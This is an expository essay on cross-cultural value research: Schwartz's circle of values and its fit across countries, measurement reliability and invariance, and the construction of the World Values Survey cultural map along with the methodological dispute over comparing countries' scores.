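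Schwartz and his co-authors wrote that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, object to the word "somewhat". They argue that the circle is not universal if the opposition between growth and self-protection disappears in some countries.

Both earlier teams had measured this opposition by averaging some centred growth items, averaging some centred self-protection items, and correlating the two averages within each sample. The correlations ran from −.7 to −.2 in Fontaine's samples and from −.7 to −.4 in the European ones. Strack and Dobewall point out that centring produces a negative correlation by itself. The size of this effect is easy to work out. If k items vary equally and all correlate equally before centring, the correlation afterwards between the average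 of m items and the average of n others is

r = −√( m × n / ((k − m) × (k − n)) )

Fontaine and colleagues used 11 growth items and 15 self-protection items out of 55, so centring alone would produce a correlation of −.31. The European study used five and seven out of 21, which gives −.40. In the samples with the weakest opposition, the answers showed no more conflict between growth and self-protection than centring alone would create.

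Strack and Dobewall instead used the uncentred answers to estimate how much of the variance came from each of the two oppositions and how much from a general habit of agreeing. Their data were 98 samples from 33 countries, collected for the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2008. The opposition between growth and self-protection accounted for 22% of the variance in Austria in 2002 but less than 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. This share correlated .76 with a country's socioeconomic development.

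These low figures have more than one explanation. In Slovakia in 2008, the opposition between personal and social values accounted for 29% of the variance, the highest share in any sample. Slovaks' answers had a clear structure, but it had one dimension instead of two. In Turkey that year, the same opposition accounted for only 10%, growth against self-protection for 2%, and the habit of agreeing for 32%. A large part of the Turkish result may therefore reflect how people used the questionnaire. Across all 98 samples, growth against self-protection tended to account for less variance when the habit of agreeing accounted for more (r = −.71).

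A flattened circle changes how neighbouring values relate to each other. Let P be a person's position on the personal–social opposition and G the position on growth against self-protection. Ignoring error, the four higher-order scores are then

- openness to change = P + G
- self-enhancement = P − G
- self-transcendence = −P + G
- conservation = −P − G

The correlation between openness to change and self-enhancement is (var P − var G) / (var P + var G). The correlation between openness to change and self-transcendence has the same size but the opposite sign. On a true circle, P and G have equal variance, so both correlations are zero. If the variance of P is three times that of G, the correlations are .5 and −.5.

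In *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) analysed data from 104 countries. They found that openness to change correlated mostly positively with self-enhancement but negatively with self-transcendence, although both are its neighbours on the circle. The correlations between neighbours were weaker in richer countries. They concluded that the opposition between growth and self-protection is pronounced only in more economically developed countries.

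Schwartz's theory allows for this, because it predicts only that neighbouring values correlate more positively, or less negatively, than values further apart. But readers of the circle naturally expect someone who cares about independence to be fairly open to caring about strangers. In most countries, people who prioritise independence are somewhat less likely to prioritise caring about strangers.

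Rudnev and colleagues explain the pattern by needs. They argue that people in poor countries have to worry about survival, so few can give priority to growth, whereas prosperity lets people's priorities vary in more ways. An earlier study by Magun, Rudnev and Peter Schmidt is consistent with this. It sorted Europeans into five groups by their value profiles. Four groups, with about 80% of the people, differed mainly in how far they favoured personal or social values. The fifth gave high priority to both openness to change and self-transcendence. It was more common in richer countries and absent from some of the less developed ones. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, correlated .48 with how well a group matched the pooled map on the growth dimension. Wealth is not the whole explanation, since South Korea also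 missed the .90 mark.

Researchers have also tested the circle within individuals, where a good fit cannot be a by-product of comparing the young with the old. Using the unfolding model described earlier, Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017) found that almost every individual in their British, American and Iranian samples had priorities that fit the circle. Tobias Gollan and Erich Witte (2014) found a good fit for more than 70% of European respondents, again with poorer results in Southern and Eastern Europe.

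### Klages's independent dimensions

The German sociologist Helmut Klages proposed that values vary along a few separate dimensions. The later version of his theory has three: security and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism. A person can be high on all of them. Klages was especially interested in "active realists", who combine old values such as duty with new ones such as self-actualisation, and who are often the most common type in his surveys. On the circle, these priorities compete. Much of the disagreement comes from centring, which subtracts a person's average rating from each of her ratings. Someone who gives every item top marks is high on all of Klages's dimensions but has no priorities after centring.

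Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values ...*, compared Schwartz's and Klages's theories using answers from 3,272 residents of Mannheim. The residents filled in both the 21-item PVQ and the Individual Reflexive Value Scale (IRVS), a questionnaire from Klages's tradition, and the researchers analysed both sets of answers with each theory's usual method. Scaling produced similar, stable circles from both questionnaires. Factor analysis confirmed Klages's dimensions in the PVQ answers but gave unstable results for the IRVS, which should have suited it best.

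This clearly supports the circle, at least in one German city. But the PVQ answers confirmed both theories, each when tested with its own method, so a good fit to the circle does not rule out a description with fewer, separate dimensions. The IRVS items also suggested a further basic value, "peace of mind", and showed that religion has a component of its own beyond its place on the circle, so Schwartz's list may be incomplete.

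### Telling neighbouring values apart

The order can be right even if two adjacent values are hard to distinguish. Psychologists say that two scales have discriminant validity if they measure different things, and for short questionnaires this is a serious problem. Random error lowers the correlation between two scales, so researchers estimate the correlation without error as

r / √(α₁ × α₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the scales. Suppose two neighbouring values correlate .50 and each scale has an alpha of .57, the average for the 21-item PVQ. The estimated correlation is .88, and the two scores are then largely measuring the same thing twice.

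Eldad Davidov and colleagues met this problem in the European Social Survey. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) report in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that researchers using the 21-item version could identify only seven values and had to merge some adjacent pairs. Strack and Dobewall also cite Desirée Knoppen and Willem Saris (2009) on how poorly this version separates the ten values, but add that the problem does not affect the broad oppositions, which don't depend on where researchers draw the borders between values.

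Schwartz has two answers to the objection that neighbouring values overlap. The first is that the theory describes a continuum, so neighbouring values should shade into each other. The second is that a longer questionnaire can separate them better. The Polish study supports the second answer, since Cieciuch and Schwartz could distinguish 15 values with 40 items, including two kinds each of universalism, achievement, self-direction, security and tradition. The first answer is a fair reading of the theory, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs ten usable scores from 21 items.

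Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the 57-item version with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a model that assigns each item to one value can reproduce the correlations between items. They modeled each higher-order set of values separately in 49 groups of respondents and applied three standard criteria of fit. The self-transcendence model passed in nearly every group, and the models for openness to change and conservation met each criterion in more than 80% of groups. The self-enhancement model, which contains achievement and the two power values, met the hardest criterion in only 22 of the 49 groups.

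Some of the misfit comes from wording. Among the achievement items, having ambitions and being successful are closer to each other than either is to having people recognise what one achieves. Schwartz and Cieciuch adjusted the model for such overlaps where they appeared in the data. The adjusted model fitted in all 49 groups, but this is weak evidence because they chose the adjustments after seeing the misfit. They also found that the original model fitted better in more developed societies (r = .55 with one index of fit), and they speculate that people who face scarcity have less use for fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest.

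This method leaves some borders between values untested. Schwartz and Cieciuch had to put face with conservation, hedonism with openness to change, and humility with self-transcendence, so they did not test whether people separate face from power or hedonism from achievement. A good fit also doesn't show how distinct two values are, because a model in which they correlate at .95 may fit very well.

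Reliability is easier to judge. For 15 of the 19 values, alpha exceeded .60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. The other four did worse:

| Value | Groups with alpha above .60 | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction: thought | 35 | .65 |
| Achievement | 27 | .60 |
| Security: personal | 16 | .58 |
| Humility | 4 | .47 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility combines restraint with putting others first, so no set of closely similar items can capture it. They would accept the low reliability because the scale can still predict attitudes and behaviour. However, low reliability makes those relationships look weaker than they are. If .47 is the true reliability, a real correlation of .50 between humility and some perfectly measured behaviour would show up as only .34. The four higher-order scores are much more reliable, with alphas above .70 in every group and an average of .84.

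More recent work supports this. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 57-item version on 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and reports that it consistently measures all 19 values in China. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's sample of 1,201 Chinese people, 15 of the 19 had passed the .60 mark.

### Comparing averages

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested measurement invariance in two steps. They first required equal loadings in all 49 groups (the metric level), then equal intercepts as well (the scalar level). They counted a step as a failure if it lowered the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, by more than .01.

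| Values | Drop with equal loadings | Further drop with equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .006 | .070 |
| Conservation | .007 | .068 |
| Openness to change | .011 | .107 |
| Self-enhancement (unadjusted) | .018 | .120 |

Requiring equal loadings across groups worsened the model's fit only slightly for most values. Openness to change slightly exceeded the limit, but Schwartz and Cieciuch count it as a pass. Self-enhancement failed even after adjustment. Researchers can therefore compare how most values relate to age or education in different groups. Requiring equal intercepts worsened the fit in every case, by roughly seven to twelve times the permitted amount, so a difference between two groups' average scores may come from the questionnaire rather than from their values. Davidov and colleagues had found the same for the seven values they could separate in the European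 Social Survey.

Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected this. They reply that researchers rarely achieve equal intercepts with so many groups, and that equal intercepts may be more likely with fewer countries. An earlier study of eight Westernised countries, using the first version of the 57-item questionnaire, found full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values in most of them. Comparing averages therefore requires testing for scalar invariance in the particular countries being compared.

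They also say that equal loadings are enough to compare the order in which groups rank values. This is doubtful, because the ranking is based on average scores. If a translation makes the items about dominance sound harsher in one language, dominance will rank lower there even if people care about it just as much. Only large gaps between values in the ranking are safe from this kind of error.

Some of the gaps are large. The table shows centred averages for some of the 19 values, with the median and interquartile range across the 49 groups.

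| Value | Middle group | Middle half of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | .79 | .56 to .89 |
| Benevolence: dependability | .73 | .55 to .91 |
| Self-direction: action | .60 | .47 to .73 |
| Universalism: concern | .50 | .38 to .67 |
| Security: societal | .32 | .13 to .44 |
| Hedonism | .23 | .09 to .48 |
| Achievement | .08 | −.05 to .28 |
| Universalism: nature | −.11 | −.24 to .09 |
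| Conformity: rules | −.26 | −.46 to −.12 |
| Tradition | −.72 | −.94 to −.33 |
| Power: resources | −1.33 | −1.59 to −.99 |
| Power: dominance | −1.40 | −1.56 to −1.11 |

Caring for close others scores 2.2 points above dominance on a six-point scale, a gap that differences in wording are unlikely to explain. Schwartz and Bardi found much the same order with the older survey in 62 countries, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and power and tradition at the bottom. The middle of the ranking is much less certain, since the gaps between many neighbouring values are smaller than the spread across groups. The broad categories also hide differences. Within universalism, concern for equality and justice ranks fifth of the 19 values, but protecting nature ranks twelfth.

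Part of this agreement may come from a shared sense of what people ought to say. Schwartz and Cieciuch gave the answer scale four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity because people think it desirable to call values important. Centring corrects for a general tendency to rate values as important, but not for a specific reluctance to admit that one likes giving orders.

People within a society can disagree widely about values even though societies rank them similarly. The middle half of the 49 groups differ by only .31 points on societal security. Among the Israeli students described earlier, supporters of nationalist parties averaged .91 points more on security than liberals did. The comparison is rough because the party figures come from an older questionnaire and from opposite ends of the spectrum, but individual students must have differed by more than these averages. Among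 the five European groups found by Magun and colleagues, people with opposite priorities also live in the same countries. We can therefore infer fairly little about a person's value profile from where they come from.

### Values and everyday behaviour

The standard study of values and ordinary conduct is Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*. They chose common behaviours in advance to express each of the ten values, and each set of behaviours correlated most positively with the value it was meant to express. It also correlated positively with the neighbours of that value, as the circle predicts. The strength of the relation varied a great deal:

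| Relation to the matching behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Bardi and Schwartz attribute the differences to social norms. Most people help their friends whether or not benevolence is their highest priority, because others expect it, while hardly anyone feels obliged to seek adventure. On their account, values influence behaviour more where norms leave people free to choose. Benevolence, the value people around the world rank highest, is one of the poorest predictors of how their behaviour differs, and part of the reason may be statistical. If nearly everyone rates it highly, the scores vary little, and a correlation of .50 shrinks to about .28 when the spread of scores is halved.

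*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) compared the 57-item PVQ with the Basic Value Survey, which gives six scores, and with a task in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger. The PVQ was the best predictor of all three outcomes, which included prosocial and pro-environmental behaviour. Part of its lead comes from having 19 scores, which give it more opportunities to match the data.

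The broad personal–social opposition holds up well in recent, larger studies. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) drew on four datasets with 176,216 people in 78 countries. Socially focused values, along with related motives and traits such as compassion, were consistently linked across countries to more prosocial and less antisocial behaviour and attitudes. Personally focused values tended to go with more prosocial and more antisocial outcomes, but the prosocial link varied substantially by country and by how it was measured. The social orientations had consistently larger effects. The meta-analysis *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* also covers prosocial and antisocial behaviour, and uses the pattern of correlations around the circle to identify which motives the two share and where they differ.

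Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer's meta-analysis *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* (2013) found that the link between values and social attitudes also depends on the conditions in which people live. *Perceived significant others values* describes the link between values and behaviour as "far from stable", because a person's immediate surroundings and the wider culture can each strengthen or weaken it. Two people with identical value profiles may therefore act differently if only one of them has neighbours who expect conformity.

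## The World Values Survey map and the dispute over comparing countries

Whereas Schwartz wrote survey questions to test a theory about individuals, Inglehart and Welzel started with the answers to national opinion surveys and looked for the broadest differences between countries. The horizontal axis of their cultural map runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put freedom, tolerance and quality of life first. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, national pride and obedience, to secular-rational values, which give these things little weight. The Nordic countries are towards the upper right, Jordan and Morocco towards the lower left, Russia and Bulgaria towards the upper left, and most of Latin America towards the lower right.

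The World Values Survey grew out of the European Values Study, which began in 1981 and at first covered mainly developed countries. Researchers completed seven waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. In each wave, they survey a representative sample from each country, usually of at least 1,000 people. According to *Cultural values*, a study of self-reported health, nobody takes part in more than one wave. The data can therefore show changes in a country but not in an individual.

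The European Values Study still runs separately but includes the same questions on cultural values, so researchers merge the two datasets into the Integrated Values Surveys. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from the merged data for 2005 to 2022, which contain 393,536 interviews from 112 countries and territories. They had to leave out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the necessary questions had no valid answers there.

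Coverage was much thinner in the early waves. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, say they found it harder to recruit colleagues and raise money in poor countries. Before 1999 the only mainly Muslim countries in the data were Turkey, Albania, Azerbaijan, Bangladesh and Pakistan, and governments in the first three had worked hard to reduce the influence of Islam.

### Ten questions out of several hundred

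The surveys contain several hundred variables, as *World Value Survey Data* notes, but the map uses only ten indicators. Five mainly concern the traditional–secular axis and the other five the survival–self-expression axis.

| Indicator | How people answer | Traditional or survival answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Traditional to secular-rational* | | |
| Importance of God in one's life | 1 to 10 | Very important |
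| Qualities that children should learn | Up to five from a list of 11 | Obedience, religious faith |
| Abortion | 1 to 10 | Never justifiable |
| Pride in one's nationality | Four degrees | Very proud |
| More respect for authority in future | Good, bad or don't mind | Good |
| *Survival to self-expression* | | |
| Aims for the country | The two most important of four | Keeping order, fighting rising prices |
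| Happiness | Four degrees | Not happy |
| Homosexuality | 1 to 10 | Never justifiable |
| Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Would never do |
| Trust | Most people can be trusted, or one must be careful | One must be careful |

Few of these are values in Schwartz's sense. Happiness is a feeling, signing a petition is an action, and trust is largely a belief about how other people behave. Inglehart and Welzel include them because, within each group of five, countries where many people give one of the answers in the last column tend to have many people who give the others. Schwartz's worry about inferring values from attitudes applies to several items. A person who would never sign a petition may care little about self-expression, or may live under a government that punishes people for signing.

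The ten indicators came after the two dimensions and are a short selection that represents them well. In 1997 Inglehart analysed more than 20 questions from 43 societies and found that the two dimensions accounted for over half of the differences between countries. They appeared again in the data for 1995 to 1998, which included 23 more countries, and in the next wave.

### From answers to coordinates

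Tao and colleagues follow the procedure that the World Values Survey Association publishes:

1. Give each answer a number. On the aims for the country, people who choose order and prices count as materialists, people who choose free speech and more say in government as postmaterialists, and people who choose one of each as mixed. On the qualities for children, only four of the 11 count, with independence and determination on one side and obedience and religious faith on the other.
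2. Standardise the numbers by subtracting the average answer to each question and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance of an answer from the average. If answers on the importance of God average 7 with a standard deviation of 3, an answer of 10 becomes +1 and an answer of 4 becomes −1. This puts ten-point scales and yes-or-no questions on the same footing.
3. Extract two components from the standardised answers and calculate each person's score on both.
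4. Rescale the scores and average them for each country.

The components come from principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated variables with a few weighted sums of them. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from person to person, provided that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The next is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. For example, if two standardised questions correlate at .4, the first component gives both the same weight and has a variance of 1.4. Each standardised question has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2 and the first component accounts for 70% of it. The second component is the difference between the two answers and accounts for the remaining 30%.

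Tao and colleagues' two components account for 39% of the variance in the ten standardised questions. If the questions were uncorrelated, any two components would account for 20%, since each would account for 10%.

Inglehart and Welzel call their method factor analysis. Strictly, factor analysis differs from principal component analysis because it separates the variance each question shares with the others from the variance unique to that question, and uses only the shared part to estimate the dimensions. The two techniques often give similar results, and many researchers use the names interchangeably.

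Before calculating the scores, researchers rotate the two axes together so that, as far as possible, each question correlates strongly with one axis and weakly with the other. This method, varimax rotation, makes the axes easier to name and does not move the countries relative to one another. Other rotations fit the data equally well. Agner Fog argued in 2020 that without rotation the strongest dimension runs diagonally from the lower left of the map to the upper right and reflects economic development, while a weaker one reflects what is distinctive about East Asia. Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Welzel himself found only weak grounds for using two dimensions instead of one. "Traditional" and "survival" are therefore convenient labels for directions on the map, and a different rotation would need different labels.

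The published formula for rescaling is

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

where PC1 is the score on the survival–self-expression component and PC2 the score on the traditional–secular component. Suppose that the people of Castara, an invented country, average 0.60 on PC1 and −0.40 on PC2. Then x is 1.81 × 0.60 + 0.38 = 1.47, and y is 1.61 × (−0.40) − 0.01 = −0.65. Castara is on the self-expression side of the map and slightly below the middle, so its people are fairly tolerant and trusting but also fairly religious or patriotic. The constants only bring new scores into line with the published map and carry no information about values. A country whose people were exactly average on both components would be at (0.38, −0.01).

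Because the formula is linear, researchers get the same result whether they average the scores before or after rescaling. But averaging the answers before extracting the components can change the result. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ran the component analysis on the average answers of 88 countries instead of on individual answers, then used the same constants. Country averages correlate differently from individual answers, so the weights can differ. The scale can differ too. Component scores for individuals usually have a standard deviation of 1 across all the people in the data, so the country averages of those scores have a standard deviation below 1. Component scores extracted from country averages have a standard deviation of at least 1 across the countries. Multiplying both by 1.81 may not produce comparable distances, so coordinates from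 one version of the map are not automatically valid on another.

### What "more than 70 percent" covers

Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, state that the two dimensions explain "more than 70 percent of the cross-national variance" in the ten indicators. This means that a country's position on the map is enough to reconstruct most of the differences between its average answers to ten questions and those of other countries. It does not mean that two numbers capture most of what people value. The figure is high partly because Inglehart and Welzel picked ten questions that represent the two dimensions well. They add that other combinations of questions give similar maps, which makes it less likely that the dimensions themselves result from the selection.

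Tao and colleagues' figure of 39% is so much lower mainly because it covers differences between people. Suppose that 20% of the variance in the answers to two questions lies between countries and 80% between people in the same country. The country averages correlate .8, but within each country the two answers correlate only .1. Across everybody in the data, the correlation is then

0.2 × .8 + 0.8 × .1 = .24

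In the same data, one component accounts for (1 + .24) / 2 = 62% of the variance among people and (1 + .8) / 2 = 90% of the variance among country averages. Averaging a thousand answers removes nearly all the differences between individual citizens, and one component accounts for more of the variance that remains.

Schwartz's circle describes how priorities go together in individuals, so if a person ranks power first, one can use it to guess their other priorities. The map instead shows how average answers go together in countries. One can calculate a single person's position on it, as Tao and colleagues do before averaging, but the two dimensions leave 61% of the variance in people's answers unexplained. Assuming that a relationship between country averages also holds between people is known as the ecological fallacy. Inglehart and Welzel accept this warning but point out that it applies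 equally to average income and birth rates, which social scientists routinely use. They are right that averaging is legitimate, as long as the averages aren't used to draw conclusions about individuals.

Inglehart and Welzel have weaker support for their claim that differences between countries "dwarf" those within them. Their evidence includes a map on which an oval representing the average standard deviation within a country covers only a small part of the chart. But even if the oval extends a full standard deviation from its centre in every direction, it would contain only about 39% of a typical country's people, assuming that scores on the two dimensions are independent and normally distributed. They also say that most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations away from the Italians. If two countries are one standard deviation apart on an axis, a random person from the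 lower country scores above a random person from the higher one about 24% of the time. At two standard deviations, this falls to 8%.

Their comparisons of groups within countries are more convincing. On the map, university-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as from other Americans, and almost four times as far from university-educated Japanese. Men and women in the same country are close together. These are again distances between averages, so they show that nationality matters more than education or sex for a group's position on the map, but not that people in the same country agree.

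### Stable positions, wealth and history

Countries hardly change their relative positions on the two axes from one wave to the next. The correlations between successive waves are .95 for survival–self-expression and .92 for traditional–secular, and they average .88 for the ten individual indicators. Inglehart and Welzel also compared the results with other surveys. The share of people who never or practically never attend religious services correlated .97 with the European Social Survey across 22 countries, and average life satisfaction correlated .94 with the Gallup World Poll across 97 countries. These correlations are strong evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of validity, because anything that regularly distorts a country's answers, such as an awkward translation or fear of the authorities, is likely to distort them in the next wave and in other surveys too.

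Inglehart and Welzel explain the positions with a revised version of modernisation theory, the idea that economic development changes societies in predictable ways. Industrialisation moves people towards secular-rational values. The later shift to a service and knowledge economy moves them towards self-expression, because people who grew up taking survival for granted can attend to other goals, and because their jobs require independent judgement. A society's religious and political history also leaves a lasting mark. In their 2005 article, Inglehart and Welzel estimated how much of the difference between countries each factor can account for on its own:

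| Axis | Economic factors alone | Cultural heritage alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | 33% | 56% | 76% |
| Survival to self-expression | 76% | 53% | 79% |

On the self-expression axis, a country's heritage adds only three percentage points to what its economy already predicts, though most of the effect of heritage overlaps with that of wealth and nobody can cleanly separate the two. Inglehart and Welzel used a model with these factors, including years of communist rule, to predict where countries would be in the survey of 1999 to 2001. The average error fit in a circle covering less than 2% of the map. However, the model included a correction for each cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe, based on how far its countries had departed from the economic prediction in earlier waves, so part of the model's success comes from the stability of countries'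 positions rather than from the theory.

When the World Values Survey announced its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), it described the long-term movement towards the upper right as an "emancipatory moral progression". The surveys can show that more people accept divorce or think God is unimportant, but not whether this is moral progress or decline. In 2020 Fred Dervin, Robyn Moloney and Ashley Simpson criticised the map for making developing countries look inferior to mainly white, Christian ones. The World Values Survey also presented self-expression as independence from kinship obligations in planning one's life, although none of the ten questions is about obligations to relatives.

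### Secular and emancipative values

In 2013 Welzel published two indices to replace the map's axes, one of secular values and one of emancipative values. Varimax rotation keeps the original axes uncorrelated across the cases in the analysis. Welzel dropped this constraint, and his indices correlate positively.

Emancipative values emphasize both freedom of choice and equal opportunities. Welzel's index of them has 12 items in four groups: freedom in how one lives (accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality), equality between men and women, personal autonomy (wanting children to be independent and imaginative), and the people's voice in public decisions. Researchers average the items to get a score between 0 and 1. The index puts abortion and homosexuality in the same group, whereas the older map places abortion mainly on the traditional–secular axis and homosexuality on the survival–self-expression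 axis.

An average of such different things can be hard to interpret. If one country scores .8 on gender equality and autonomy but .2 on lifestyle and voice, and another scores .5 on all four, both have an emancipative score of .5. Yet people in the first country want independent daughters and condemn divorce, while people in the second hold moderate views on all four. Whether this makes the index a bad measure depends on how the items relate to what Welzel wants it to measure.

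### Reflective and formative measurement

In reflective measurement, survey items are effects of what researchers want to measure. For example, someone who values security will tend to identify both with a person who wants secure surroundings and with a person who wants a strong state. The items should therefore correlate, and researchers can replace one with another of the same kind without changing what they measure. If the items don't correlate in some country, there is a problem with the measurement there. The usual tests of invariance assume reflective measurement, because they model each answer as caused by an underlying value.

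In formative measurement, the items make up the index, as income, education and life expectancy make up the Human Development Index. There doesn't have to be a hidden quantity called development that causes people to live longer and stay in school. Replacing life expectancy with the number of cinemas would give a different index, even if the two correlated closely. The items don't have to correlate, so the usual tests of invariance lose much of their force, and whoever builds the index has to defend the choice of items and their weights on other grounds.

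Principal component analysis falls awkwardly between the two. It produces a weighted sum, as a formative index does, but the weights depend on how the items correlate. This makes sense if the correlations reflect something underlying, but it is strange if the items simply make up the index. Rudnev makes a related objection to Welzel in the paper *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* Welzel had called the emancipative index formative, but had also defended it by showing that its items had similar component loadings in ten cultural zones.

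### Can researchers compare the scores?

Welzel was replying there to Bomhoff and Gu, who argued in 2012 that the self-expression index is not consistent in East Asia. The larger dispute began when José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested value scores from the World Values Survey for measurement invariance. They found that the model fitted poorly and that the scores were not comparable across countries. Rudnev and Hermann Dülmer had tried something similar earlier, and Rudnev reports that his statistical models produced no solution because the items functioned so differently between countries.

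Welzel and Inglehart (2015) reject the equivalence test in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argue that patterns among country averages exist in their own right and need not repeat the patterns among individuals. They also argue that a measure's validity depends on whether it correlates with conditions outside the survey, such as democracy, more than on whether its items agree with one another. They use emancipative values to show that a measure's items can correlate poorly among individuals while its country averages still have strong and important links to other variables.

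The argument about levels is sound. In the two-question example above, the answers barely correlate within countries but correlate .8 between them, which is not a contradiction. Prosperity might make a whole society more tolerant of divorce and keener on children's independence, without the most tolerant citizens being the ones who most want independent children. This shows that a country's average can be meaningful even when the items correlate weakly within the country, but not that the same average means the same thing in two countries. If people in one of them hesitate to admit that they accept homosexuality, their average will be too low however the items correlate.

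Welzel and Inglehart deal with this by relying on correlations with outside measures, which are certainly strong. In the 2010 article, self-expression values correlated .81 with national income per person, and on average .77 with ten indicators of economic development and .79 with ten social and political indicators. The highest correlation, .85, was with an index of effective democracy that Inglehart and Welzel constructed themselves, but the World Bank's index of lawful and non-corrupt government came close at .82. They also answered the suspicion that data from poor countries are too unreliable to use. The average correlation with the development indicators was .57 among rich countries alone, so adding the poorer countries strengthened it. If the answers from those countries were mostly random, they would probably have weakened it.

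But distortions that follow development or democracy would also strengthen the correlation. Suppose that a country's true average is unrelated to democracy, but people in less democratic countries understate how much they favour free speech and petitions. If these distortions vary as much between countries as the true averages do, and follow the level of democracy exactly, the measured scores will correlate with democracy at 1/√2, or .71. Real distortions are unlikely to be so large or so regular. Still, a high correlation alone can't show whether a measure is good or biased when the bias has the same causes as the outcome.

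Rudnev adds that a researcher who looks for a variable that correlates with national income will certainly find one, but the correlation does not show what the variable measures. It is also circular to validate an index by its link with democracy and then use that link as evidence that values promote democracy. His sharpest complaint is that Welzel and Inglehart treat inconsistent answers in a country such as Uganda as a sign that people there do not yet have a clear idea of self-expression, which would mean that no answers from Ugandans could count against the index. Rudnev is an opponent in the dispute and his summary may be unkind, but Welzel and Inglehart do need a way to tell an undeveloped value from a bad questionnaire.

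### What a more flexible test rescues

Boris Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that Welzel's index is not invariant across either countries or cultural zones. He also found that it combines several value dimensions that relate differently to political outcomes, including effective democracy. This is a serious problem even for someone who cares only about how the index correlates with such outcomes. If accepting divorce correlates with democracy and wanting independent children does not, the average of the two will still correlate with democracy, and readers will attribute the correlation to the whole index when it comes from only one part.

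Sokolov then used an approximate Bayesian test. An ordinary test of invariance requires the loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal in every country, which is almost certainly false with dozens of countries. In the approximate test, researchers assume in advance that the differences between countries are probably close to zero, then check whether the data are compatible with that assumption. If they set the variance of a difference at .01, they expect about 95% of the differences to be smaller than .2. Many small differences that roughly cancel out do little harm to a comparison of averages, but a few large ones still make the model fail.

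At least one part of the index passed the tests. Sokolov calls this part pro-choice values and concludes that researchers can validly measure it and compare it between countries. This result is not surprising, since the items all concern whether private conduct is justifiable and use the same ten-point scale. Sokolov also argues from thought experiments and data that emancipative values are reflective, which would make Welzel's index subject to the tests after all.

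### Answers near the end of the scale

In 2021 Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues replied that methodologists overstate the problem. They argued that much of the apparent non-invariance arises because answer scales have fixed endpoints, and does not prove that people in different cultures understand the questions differently. When nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest possible answer, the answers vary too little to correlate much with anything else.

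The effect can be large. Suppose that half of a population wants children to be independent and half accepts abortion. If these are the same people, the two answers correlate perfectly. Now suppose that in another country half want independent children but only 2% accept abortion, and that all of the 2% are among the half. The link could not be closer, yet the correlation between the two answers is only

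√( (.02 × .50) / (.50 × .98) ) = .14

A researcher comparing the two countries would find very different loadings and might conclude that people in the second understand the questions differently. Welzel and his colleagues say that such a result is inconclusive and makes no practical difference to how the measure relates to other variables.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that the argument about endpoints ignores factor analysis for ordered categories. This method assumes that each person has a continuous attitude and gives a higher answer once the attitude passes a threshold. It estimates the correlation between the attitudes, not between the recorded answers. In the example, it would place the threshold for accepting abortion very high in the second country and would still find an extremely close link.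 This largely answers Welzel's objection to testing in general, but his criticism still applies to tests that treat answers as points on an unlimited scale. In practice, 2% of a sample of 1,000 is also only 20 people, too few for any method to reveal much about how their other answers are related.

Meuleman and colleagues also argue that Welzel and his co-authors give no adequate theoretical reason for treating value measures as formative and do not discuss how doing so makes the measures harder to validate. Meuleman and colleagues add that correlating countries' average scores with outside measures such as democracy already assumes that a higher score means more of the same thing everywhere. They use two examples to show that conclusions can change substantially when this assumption is false. This objection is decisive against using such correlations as a substitute for invariance tests.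 Welzel and his co-authors are still right about the more modest point that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently.

Schwartz's 2006 result is better evidence for Inglehart and Welzel. He used a different questionnaire and different kinds of samples, and found groupings of 76 countries that Inglehart and Welzel describe as very similar to their own. A distortion could produce this similarity only if it affected both sets of questions in much the same way. But the groupings could still be similar even if the exact position of each country were wrong.

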